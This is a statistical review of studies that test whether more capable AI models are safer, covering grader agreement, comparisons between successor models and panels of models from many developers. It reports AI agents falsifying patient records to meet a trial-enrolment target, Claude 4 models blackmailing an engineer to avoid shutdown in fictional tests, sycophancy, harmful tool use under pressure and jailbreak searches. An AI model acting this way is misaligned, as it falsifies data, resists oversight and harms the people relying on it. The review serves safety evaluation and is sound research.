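Some studies find that automated graders agree well with people. Zhou and colleagues had a person label 185 responses from their study without seeing the grader's verdicts. The person and the grader agreed on unsafe responses with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two automated graders with three people on 80 examples. For final responses, the automated graders agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other, with average correlations of 0.82 and 0.78.

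Human labels are also imperfect. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 responses and resolved their disagreements, but still classed 108 as ambiguous. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, but some disagreement between graders and people probably reflects unclear definitions of harm.

Raw agreement can be high simply because most responses are safe. Two graders who each flag 5% of responses at random would agree about 90% of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

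kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two automated graders in Zhou and colleagues' study agreed on 95.2% of responses, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.67. These figures imply that when one grader called a response unsafe, the other did so only about 70% of the time. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap when they asked the model Command-A to grade the same advice in six languages. Its safety verdicts matched 98.7% of the time, but a similar chance-corrected measure was 0.09. Such measures can be unstable when nearly every verdict is the same, so Vishnubhotla and colleagues also report raw agreement.

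Even a high kappa between automated graders leaves open whether they are right, because they may share the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly graders' errors were correlated when choosing the better of two responses. If the average correlation between n graders' errors is ρ, they provide about as much independent information as

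n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

graders whose errors are unrelated. Ten open graders had an average correlation of 0.21, so they counted as about 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reached a similar result, with nine graders worth between 2.0 and 2.4.

More accurate graders do not solve this problem. In Hossain and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a general benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time, which was below their average accuracy of 71%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models, and models from the same developer, tend to make the same mistakes.

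Panels of graders can still be useful when their errors differ. In one of Messing's experiments, language models judged which country a response favoured, and nine people provided the reference labels. A single combination of grader, instructions and temperature matched the majority human label 76% of the time on average. Averaging over graders and temperatures raised this to 80%.

High agreement between graders shows that replacing one with another would change few verdicts, but not that the verdicts are correct. For some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the graders were almost unanimous and consistently disagreed with the human labels. But when two graders give opposite verdicts on the same response under the same definition of harm, one of them must be wrong.

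Agreement with people is better evidence, but averaging it over all models can hide the errors that matter for a trend. The grader in the invented panel produces a false safety trend even though it agrees with the true labels on 93% of responses overall, which would be considered a success in most validation studies. Its agreement is 94.5% on the weakest model's responses and 91.5% on the strongest model's.

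## Comparisons of older models with their successors

Many claims about safety trends come from testing an old model and its successor with the same prompts and the same grader, which can make a single comparison quite precise. Showing a trend requires several such comparisons that agree, and some reason to think that the scores moved because of capability and not something else that changed between releases.

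### Two systems, six months apart

The shortest series, from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), has two points. Expert testers tried to find a universal jailbreak for each of two leading systems released six months apart. A universal jailbreak is an attack that defeats a system's safeguards across many harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. The testers needed 10 minutes for the first system, because a publicly known attack worked, and over 7 hours for the second, which required a new attack and about 40 times as much effort.

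Two data points can't show how much results scatter around a trend, so they give no confidence interval for its slope. Even the factor of 40 is uncertain, because each search time comes from a single search. If testers were equally likely to find an attack at every moment of a search, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of average search times would run from just above 1 to about 1,600. Expert search times probably vary less than that, and the testers also needed a new attack for the second system, which is further evidence that it was harder to break.

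The UK AI Security Institute describes significant progress in certain systems, but warns that safeguards have improved unevenly and that its findings are not a forecast. Its testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined. Two recent systems from different providers took very different amounts of expert time to jailbreak for the same category of request, so a large difference can appear without six months of progress. The Institute thinks that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work developers put into them, and it found almost no correlation between capability and robustness in a wider set of models. Anyone extending the 40-fold increase into the future would have to assume that developers will keep raising their effort at the same pace.

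### Counting rises and falls across families

With more pairs, a researcher can ask whether successors are usually safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compared nine current models with predecessors from the same product families. Its benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios in which an AI agent can hit a performance target by breaking a rule. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. The other 25 have a lab value just above the limit, and the agent can edit the files. MiniMax-M2.7 rewrote all 25 records, reasoning that the values might be data entry errors.

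Each scenario has two versions, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only makes the target attractive, which gives 80 runs per model. Four language models grade each run for severity from 0 to 5, and none grades its own runs. A median grade of 3 or more counts as a failure. To calculate the intervals below, Li and colleagues resampled the scenarios 10,000 times, keeping both versions of a scenario together and using the same resampled scenarios for the old and new models.

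| Family | Versions | Old failure rate | New failure rate | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 | 11.3 to 34.8 |
| GPT | 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 | 4.9 to 26.2 |
| Qwen (small) | 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 | −11.8 to 21.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 | −11.2 to 15.0 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
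| GLM | 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 | −20.0 to 9.3 |
| MiniMax M | 2 → 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 | −15.0 to 1.8 |
| Qwen (large) | 3-Max → 3.6-Max | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 | −22.3 to 9.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 | −26.0 to 2.3 |

The failure rate rose in four families and fell in five. Only the changes for Grok and GPT, both rises, have intervals that exclude zero. Among nine comparisons, one or two intervals can exclude zero by chance. Grok's rise is nearly four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. GPT's rise, about 2.7 standard errors, narrowly misses significance if the 0.05 threshold is divided by nine to allow for the number of tests.

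Most of the intervals are wide because failures depend heavily on the scenario. Two of the 40 scenarios involve almost the same task, checking whether experimental data meet a statistical threshold. The 12 current models failed 66.7% of the time when preparing a journal submission and 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. A different set of 40 scenarios could easily have turned several of these increases into decreases, or the reverse. The intervals also don't account for any error that the four graders share, since no person checked the grades.

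Li and colleagues conclude that adopting a successor does not guarantee that safety is maintained. One clear counterexample is enough to establish that, and Grok is one. Whether successors are usually safer has to be judged across the nine model families, which split five to four. A sign test ignores the size of each change and calculates how often coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Nine families cannot split more evenly than five to four, so the p-value is 1.

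That result is weak evidence for any conclusion, including that safety has stalled. The 95% interval for the share of families in which the failure rate falls runs from 21% to 86%. For a p-value below 0.05, the failure rate would have to move in the same direction in at least eight of the nine families. That would happen only about one time in five if successors really were safer in 70% of families. The sizes of the changes add little information. The failure rate rose by 1.3 points on average, with a 95% interval from a fall of 7.3 to a rise of 9.9.

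The count also depends on the measure. On the same runs with the same graders, average severity fell in seven families and rose in two. That count looks much more favourable, but it is still not significant (p = 0.18). The intervals exclude zero for the falls in GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro, and for the rise in Grok.

Claude Opus 4.5 failed once in 80 runs and Opus 4.7 never did, so the recorded improvement is one fewer failure. Li and colleagues put the upper bound on Opus 4.7's failure rate at 8.8%, based on 40 scenarios rather than 80 runs because the two versions of each scenario are not independent. The benchmark is too easy for both models, so it can't show whether the newer one is safer.

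A few model families can be enough to show a trend if they all change in the same direction. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) followed seven model families through three successive stages each, using 119 programming tasks. Each of the 32 models wrote 100 programs per task. Automated tests then checked whether each program worked and whether it withstood an attack. In all seven families, the newest flagship wrote more programs that were both working and secure than the first flagship did. A sign test on this seven-out-of-seven result gives a p-value of 0.016.

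Part of this improvement comes from a rise in capability, because a program has to work before it can count as secure. The study's main measure is therefore the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that both work and are secure. With one attempt per task, the gap also shrank in all seven families, by between 3 and 18 points, although Google's fall of 3 points is not significant by itself. The share of programs that worked rose from 69% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share that both worked and were secure rose only slightly more, so the gap barely moved, even though Google's flagship improved more in security than any other.

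The sign test assumes that the seven families are independent, which is doubtful here. The tasks were public before most of these models came out, so newer models from every developer may have trained on them, which would shift the results for all seven families in the same direction. Such training would not explain why almost every model, old or new, still failed to strip line breaks from text it wrote to a log.

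The choice of model families also affected the results. An earlier study on the same tasks followed GPT, Claude and Llama, and found that the gap narrowed for the two proprietary families but not for Llama, the only open family in the study (one whose weights anyone can download). Santos de Moura and colleagues tested five other open families, and in each the gap had narrowed significantly by the newest stage on at least one of their two measures.

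### Reversals between the first model and the last

Comparing only the first and last models hides changes between them. Santos de Moura and colleagues also gave models credit for any success in 50 attempts. Under this scoring, the gap is roughly the share of tasks for which a model wrote a working program but no secure one in 50 attempts. It widened at the middle stage by 7.4 points for Qwen, 4.2 for Z.ai and 3.6 for Moonshot. It then narrowed in all three families, and the gap for Z.ai's newest model was 7.7 points smaller than for its first. Comparing only those two Z.ai models would show the improvement but miss the wider gap that developers faced if they upgraded in between.

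The setbacks are uncertain. They are among 14 comparisons, and their p-values range from 0.005 to 0.028, so none would survive a strict correction for multiple tests. None of the three families shows a significant widening when each model has only one attempt. Qwen's middle model was also a specialized coding model that answers without reasoning first, whereas the Qwen models before and after it reason. A different middle model might have removed that reversal.

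Google's open Gemma models show a larger one. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, attacked four generations with an evolutionary search. The search disguises harmful requests in various ways, then repeatedly keeps the most successful attack of each type and alters it, for 200 rounds. Mitra ran it three times per model with different random seeds, and a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, graded the responses.

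| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (billions of parameters) | 7 | 9 | 12 | 31 |
| Attack success rate | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Standard deviation across seeds (points) | 3.7 | 10.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Responses that were not refusals | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Harmful responses to 400 undisguised requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

A report written after Gemma 3 would have described worsening safety, but a comparison of Gemma 1 with Gemma 4 would show improvement. Across all four generations, the rank correlation between release order and attack success is −0.4, and with only four models, no order could be statistically significant. Mitra declines to fit a line to four points. The overall rates also hide differences between types of harm. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, attack success on cybercrime requests fell from 83% to 2%, but on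 misinformation requests it fell only from 80% to 53%, still far above Gemma 2's 17%.

Repeating the search shows only how much its results vary on one model, not how much generations vary. Every run against Gemma 3 succeeded more often than every run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But comparing two models with three runs each gives only 20 ways to split the six runs into two groups of three, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The paper's first version gave p-values of 0.030 and 0.032, which Mitra later traced to a programming error and withdrew. With a fourth seed for each model, the smallest possible value would be 2/70, or 0.029.

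The undisguised requests provide firmer evidence that Gemma 3 was worse than Gemma 2. With 400 requests per model, the difference is 6.1 points, with a 95% interval of about 2.3 to 9.9 even without a paired analysis. The four generations differ in more than age. Each is larger than the last, and Gemma 3 was the first that could process images, which Mitra suggests may have disrupted its safety training.

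Mitra's first version also counted every response that was not a refusal as a successful attack, though many of those responses were harmless. This overstated harmful successes by a factor of two to three for attacks on the model they had evolved against, and by a factor of 6 to 16 for attacks replayed on other generations. The four generations rank in the same order under both definitions, but the rates of harmful success are still doubtful. When a larger model regraded 46 responses that the small grader had labeled harmful, it labeled 34 of them harmful.

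### Responses counted as models

A short series of models can yield a tiny p-value if the analysis treats each response, rather than each model, as a data point. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in three generations of Google's Gemini. Eight models answered 350 prompts that invite flattery or false agreement, under three system prompts, producing 8,830 responses. A Gemini model graded the responses from 1 (no sycophancy) to 5. Without added instructions, the average score was 1.90 for Gemini 2.0, 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 and 2.01 for Gemini 3.0.

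Keough then asked whether larger models are more or less sycophantic than smaller ones, and whether the answer changed between generations. Gemini 2.0 had no large Pro version, so the comparison covers six models. The averages below cover all three system prompts, and the figure for Flash-Lite is derived from the average for its generation.

| | Pro models | Flash models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Pro 1.94 | Flash 1.71, Flash-Lite about 1.84 |
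| Gemini 3.0 | Pro Preview 1.42, Pro Low 1.50 | Flash 1.53 |

The Pro model was more sycophantic than the Flash models in Gemini 2.5, but the Pro models were slightly less so in Gemini 3.0. Keough describes this as a return to standard scaling, in which greater capability improves safety. The supporting test gives F(1, 6486) = 18.29, with a p-value of about 0.00002. An F statistic compares the variation an effect explains with the variation left over. The leftover variation has 6,486 degrees of freedom, which is the 6,490 responses minus one for each of the four group averages in the table.

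But the conclusion is about how size relates to sycophancy, and only six models differ in size or generation. Six models minus four group averages leaves two degrees of freedom. The test can be redone with the model averages:

- The Pro average exceeds the Flash average by 0.165 in Gemini 2.5 and falls short of it by 0.07 in Gemini 3.0, so the difference changes by about 0.24.
- Two cells of the table contain two models each. Those models differ by 0.13 and 0.08, which implies a scatter between similar models of about 0.08.
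- With that scatter, the standard error of the change is about 0.13, so the change is 1.8 standard errors. With two degrees of freedom, significance requires 4.3.

| Unit of analysis | Cases | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 6,490 | 6,486 | 0.00002 |
| Model | 6 | 2 | about 0.2 |

Both rows use the same data and averages, so the tiny first p-value comes from pseudo-replication. The second p-value is rough because two pairs of models give only a very rough estimate of the scatter. The first calculation hides this real uncertainty in the evidence.

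Keough recognises that responses to the same prompt resemble each other. He estimates that this reduces the 8,830 responses to the equivalent of about 1,716 independent ones and makes the published intervals 2.3 times too narrow. His adjustment does not account for the resemblance among the thousand or so responses from the same model, which is what matters for a claim about size.

If the claim covers only the models tested, the prompts are the right unit of analysis. Keough compares the three generations prompt by prompt and still finds a very clear difference, so these models do behave differently on these prompts, at least according to this grader. The grader is one of the eight models and got the lowest sycophancy score, but a check against an outside grader found no sign that it favoured its own generation.

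When each model counts as one observation, the evidence for the jump at Gemini 2.5 is also stronger than the evidence for an effect of size. All three Gemini 2.5 models scored higher than all five others. If the generation labels were assigned at random, the three models labelled 2.5 would take the top three places in one of 56 possible arrangements, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.036. The evidence is weaker than this p-value suggests, because models of the same generation share much of their training and nobody had singled out Gemini 2.5 before seeing the scores.

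The system prompt affected the average score more than the model generation did. A short instruction to put truth above agreement lowered the score from 2.21 to 1.16, a larger change than the 0.74 between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. Small differences in default instructions between releases could therefore look like a trend in the models.

### Users and dates that change with the model

The studies described so far all used prompts made for testing. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used real conversations that 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated from their ChatGPT histories. The study covers 14,420 conversations about health in which a single major model gave all the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the safety of the advice from 1 to 7, and scores of 3 or lower counted as high-risk.

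| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

In each country, the high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, though GPT-4o and GPT-5 were nearly equal. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report p-values below 0.0001 for the relation between release order and safety in all four countries. Those p-values are based on the number of conversations, but the comparison covers only five models. Including four countries does not add models, because people in all of them used the same five. In India, the rank correlation between release order and high-risk share is 0.4 across the five models. Without GPT-5.2, which has only 30 to 282 conversations per country, it would be 1.

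Changes in what people ask can skew comparisons based on real conversations, but not those based on fixed prompts. People may have trusted GPT-5.1 with more serious questions than they asked GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT's early days. The rise remained after Roy Chowdhury and Garimella adjusted for country and type of question. Among 240 people who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions, they found that 19.0% of conversations with GPT-5 were high-risk, compared with 27.8% of those with GPT-5.1.

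This check rules out a difference in users between the two models, but the same people may have asked the later model different questions, for instance because an illness had got worse. Sending the earlier questions to the later model would show whether the difference in results came from the model or from the questions.

Longer conversations are more likely to be scored as high-risk, because each conversation receives the score of its worst answer. If every answer has an independent 5% chance of being high-risk, a conversation with four answers is high-risk 19% of the time, and one with eight answers 34% of the time. If newer models keep people talking for longer, which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella list among the possible causes, the high-risk share could rise steeply without any answer becoming less safe.

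The study acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effect of the model from that of the time period, and it claims only that risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 complicates even this claim, since its high-risk share was lower than GPT-5.1's in all four countries. The study treats only the drops in India and Nigeria as a break in the pattern. It is still useful evidence against assuming that better benchmark scores carry over to the questions people actually ask.

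### Training that changes with the model

Anthropic's tests for blackmail show a large improvement, and its cause is unusually well documented. In 2025 the company placed models from several developers in fictional dilemmas, and some of them, including its own Claude 4 models, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a few months after Claude 4, almost never did. A plot of blackmail rates against capability for these Claude releases would show a steep safety trend.

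In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the improvement to changes in safety training. Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, while the blackmail test gives the model software tools to use. To find out what would help, the researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different extra training. They then measured how often each copy misbehaved, on average, across tests for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

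| Extra training | Amount (millions of tokens) | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 | 3% |
| More dilemmas of that kind | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 | about 1% |

All five rows use the same starting model, so differences in general capability can hardly explain a fall from 22% to 1%. Training alone can produce a change of the size seen between releases. The released models are therefore good evidence that Anthropic reduced blackmail, but almost no evidence that more capable models blackmail less. Capability might still help indirectly, for example if stronger models draw broader lessons from the same training. Testing that would require giving the same safety training to models of different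 capability.

The series also poorly predicts behaviour outside the test. Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on invented scenarios built like the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell nearly to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. In the experiments, too, training on test-like dilemmas improved the test score but not the results on a separate automated audit, whereas training on the advice data improved both.

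A plot of blackmail rates would thus exaggerate the progress from Claude 4 to Sonnet 4.5 and miss the progress from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, because a rate already near zero can hardly fall further. Publishing the test may also have made it less informative. Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on models whose initial training predates the publication, so that those models could not have read about the scenario. Newer models may have read about it, and a low blackmail rate could be partly due to their recognising the test.

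## Comparisons across many models from many developers

Each product family contains few models, so researchers who want more data points test models from many developers together and ask whether the more capable ones are safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues did this in *Safetywashing* (2024) with dozens of models, since replaced by newer ones. Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability, and they warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Later comparisons test AI agents as well as question answering, and their results are less consistent. Whether safety rises with capability in these comparisons depends on the test, the scoring rule and the choice of models.

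### Correlations that changed as panels grew

The July 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues is especially informative because the team reported its estimates again after adding models. One early result looked like a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, R-Judge and AgentHarm. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether each one is unsafe. Its specificity is the share of harmless records it correctly calls harmless. In AgentHarm, a model's safety score is higher the less of each harmful task it completes. Among the first seven models, those with higher specificity on R-Judge tended to have lower safety scores on AgentHarm.

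The table shows what happened to this correlation and four others. Misalignment safety is how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking across 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. Jailbreak safety is based on 50 forbidden requests, each inserted into three published jailbreak templates.

| Pair of scores | Smaller panel | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18 models) |
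| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | +0.85 (9) | +0.16 (20) |
| R-Judge specificity and misalignment safety, adjusted for capability | +0.41 (18) | +0.23 (25) |
| Capability and misalignment safety | −0.44 (21) | −0.16 (40) |
| Capability and jailbreak safety | +0.08 (21) | +0.34 (41) |

The rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models was not strong evidence of a trade-off, as its p-value is about 0.14. Wang and colleagues also drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, and a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. If two rankings of seven models were unrelated, chance alone would produce a correlation that large 27% of the time. The later value of +0.02 is also imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.45 to +0.48, and leaving out one developer at a time gives estimates from −0.22 to +0.39.

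The correlation between specificity and MMLU is harder to dismiss as noise, because 0.85 with nine models is significant at the 1% level, but it still fell to 0.16. A significance test accounts for chance in drawing nine models from a population, but not for the first nine being different in kind from the next eleven. Wang and colleagues also replaced developers' published capability scores with their own measurements during the project, which may explain part of the drop.

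In the original panel, more capable models appeared to blackmail and leak more often: capability and misalignment safety had a correlation of −0.44 (95% interval −0.85 to +0.09). The team then added models in two stages. Before the second stage, it predicted that the pooled correlation would be between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The new estimate, −0.16, was in the predicted range, but its interval (−0.54 to +0.22) still included −0.44.

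The correlation may not have changed with the newer models, since the direct estimate of the change is +0.27, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.78. The 19 added models on their own have a correlation of +0.07. A changed mix of developers does not explain the observed shift, because subsets of the larger panel with the original mix still give about −0.17.

The data also don't establish that a trend emerged in jailbreak safety. The original correlation of +0.08 was indistinguishable from zero, while the later correlation of +0.34 has an interval from 0.03 to 0.60. But the interval for the change runs from −0.14 to +0.69, so the correlation may not have changed.

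Some effects are large enough to detect with 20 models. Capability correlated at +0.60 with success on a set of customer-service tasks and at −0.41 with misalignment safety on the same 20 models. The gap of 1.00 has an interval from 0.49 to 1.48, and it stays at 0.90 or more whichever developer is left out. In this panel, general knowledge was associated with competence at tasks but not, in the same way, with good behaviour. The team did not run the customer-service tasks on the added models, so it is unknown whether the contrast would hold with them included. Most of the other relations in the audit were too weak for the panel to detect. With 18 models, it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, and it had about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4.

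### Failing to find a relation

The UK AI Security Institute plotted models' GPQA scores against their robustness to attack and reported an R² of 0.097, meaning that a fitted line accounts for about 10% of the variance. The Institute wrote that it had not yet seen strong evidence that more capable systems resist attack better, and that improvements in capability "do not reliably translate to stronger safeguards". The second statement is stronger, and the data support it less well.

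The data come from a competition that the Institute ran in spring 2025 with Gray Swan AI, a security company. According to their joint paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models. The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, so the R² was probably calculated from 19 data points.

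The correlation between capability and robustness is +0.31, the square root of 0.097. It is positive because the joint paper describes more capable models as somewhat less vulnerable. Fisher's transformation turns this into z = 0.32, with a standard error of 1/√16, or 0.25. The 95% interval for z runs from −0.17 to 0.81, which corresponds to correlations from −0.17 to +0.67. Using all 22 models would change this only slightly, to between −0.13 and +0.65.

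These data are therefore compatible with both no relation and quite a strong one. If the true correlation were 0.31, a panel of 19 models would give a significant result only about a quarter of the time. To show that capability makes no important difference, a study would have to rule out every correlation large enough to matter. If correlations beyond 0.3 in either direction matter, this would require at least 44 independent models, even if the estimated correlation were exactly zero.

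*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* supports its sceptical reading with pairs of models. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capabilities but differ a lot in robustness, while GPT-4.5 is far larger than GPT-4o without being proportionally more robust. Pairs like these are common even when there is a trend. If two scores are normally distributed with correlation r, the share of pairs in which the more capable model is the less robust one is

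½ − arcsin(r) / π.

If capability and safety scores are jointly normal, a random pair of models runs against the overall trend about 40% of the time when the correlation is 0.31, and about 25% of the time when it is 0.7. These exceptions show that capability is a poor guide to the safety of any particular model, which matters to someone choosing one, but they are weak evidence about the trend's slope.

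The choice of attacks may also have biased the correlation. Attacks worked best on the models they were designed for, and at least two of the 19 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the competition, so nobody had designed attacks for them. Models added after the competition may therefore look more robust than they are. If they were also among the more capable models, the true correlation could be lower than 0.31.

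*PropensityBench* has an even larger gap between the number of tests and the number of models. In each of its 5,874 tasks, an agent can do a job with a safe tool or a harmful one. The researchers make the safe tool fail every time, then send up to 12 messages that increasingly pressure the agent to finish. They count how often it uses the harmful tool. The rates ranged from 10.5% for o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the standard deviation over three complete runs was at most 1.2 points for any model.

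These measurements are precise, but they cover only 12 models. With so few models, a correlation of 0.10 has a 95% interval from −0.50 to +0.64, and the smallest true correlation detectable with 80% power is 0.73. The direction is also unclear, because the text describes a correlation between capability and safety while the chart's caption describes one between capability and harmful choices, but this hardly matters with an interval so wide. The benchmark's claim of decoupling may be true, but 12 models are too few to establish it.

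### How many independent models a panel contains

All these intervals assume that the models are independent, but models from one developer share data and methods, and sometimes a base model. In the competition, models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. Scores in *PropensityBench* also cluster by developer. Its three Gemini models chose the harmful tool in 68% to 79% of tasks, while three of the four OpenAI models did so in a third of tasks or fewer. Differences between the five developers account for about 71% of the variance in the 12 scores, compared with the 36% or so expected if the developer made no difference.

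How much this reduces the information in a trend depends on how each developer's models are spread along the capability axis. If a panel has N models and developer g contributes n_g of them, the variance of the slope grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (k − 1) × ρx × ρy, with k = Σn_g² / N.

Here ρx is the correlation between the capability scores of two models from the same developer, and ρy is the correlation between their distances from the line. The original panel of 22 models had six from OpenAI, three each from Meta, Qwen and Mistral, two each from DeepSeek and Amazon, and one each from three other developers, so k is 74/22, or about 3.4.

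Suppose ρy is 0.5. If each developer's models were all equally capable, ρx would be 1, the factor would be 2.2, and the 22 models would give about as much information as 10 independent ones. With a ρx of 0.3, they would give about as much as 16. If each developer's models covered the whole range of capability, ρx would be near zero and almost no information would be lost, because the trend could be estimated within each developer's models. A team that cannot add developers can therefore still estimate the trend more precisely by choosing both weak and strong models from each one.

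Wang and colleagues' strongest result was a correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm safety and jailbreak safety, adjusted for capability, over 19 models. To account for dependence among models from the same developer, they resampled developers instead of models. They drew eight developers with replacement from the eight in the panel, so some could appear more than once, with all their models, while others dropped out. They recalculated the correlation for every possible draw. This gave an interval of 0.17 to 0.97, compared with about 0.38 to 0.89 if the models are treated as independent.

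The relation still holds, which is unsurprising because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. But two models had no usable AgentHarm score, and if both had scored 0.90, the interval would include zero. Wang and colleagues treat the developer-level interval as descriptive, not as a formal test. There are only eight developers, and they may not be independent of each other. In the competition, attacks that people found on one developer's model often worked on other developers' models.

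Comparing models only with others from the same developer removes the effect of whatever those models have in common. The next table gives the correlation between capability and safety within each of the six developers with at least four models in the expanded panel.

| Developer | Jailbreak safety | Misalignment safety | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
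| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Weighted average | +0.26 | −0.14 | 30 |

The averages are close to those for the whole panel, but they hide strong correlations in opposite directions. Safety rises with capability at Anthropic and OpenAI and falls at Mistral, but each correlation is based on only four to eight models, and even Mistral's perfect decline would not be significant in a permutation test. If the differences are real, no single slope describes all developers, and a trend fitted to them together depends mainly on which developers supplied the most models.

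Developers also differ in safety at similar levels of capability. Among developers with at least three models, the developer accounts for roughly a third of the variation in misalignment safety that remains after adjusting for capability, and over half of the remaining variation in jailbreak safety. o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had nearly equal capability scores, but their misalignment safety scores were 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19. The capability score covers only static knowledge, so these models may differ in other abilities. But the spread fits the Institute's view that safeguards depend mostly on the effort developers put into them.

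### A hundred data points from ten models

Some studies get more data points by testing each model in several languages. For *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote jailbreak prompts for ten countries, each in a local language and built around local institutions. One prompt for South Korea, for example, concerns fraud with the lump-sum deposits that tenants there pay. The team tested ten leading models on 450 prompts per country. They also gave the models 500 questions from a multilingual version of MMLU to see whether general ability explained the results.

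Across all 100 pairs of a model and a language, the correlation between accuracy on the questions and attack success was −0.47, so attacks failed more often where ability was higher. But the pairs come from only ten models, and attack success varied much more between models than between languages. Average attack success ranged from 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3, while the averages for the ten languages ranged from 34.5% to 57.0%. The p-value would be below one in a million if the 100 pairs were independent, but a correlation of −0.47 over ten independent models would have a p-value of about 0.17.

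Choi and colleagues then subtracted from each result the model's average across languages and the language's average across models. The remainders show whether a model is easier to attack in the languages where its ability is unusually low for that model. The correlation in these remainders was −0.03.

The drop means that the correlation across the 100 pairs came from differences between whole models and between whole languages. It does not show that capable models are no safer than weak ones, because subtracting each model's average removes the differences that a safety trend describes. There are still only ten data points on that question. The correlation of −0.03 measures whether a model is less safe in the languages it is weaker in. On these data, general ability in a language explains little of the variation in a model's safety between languages.

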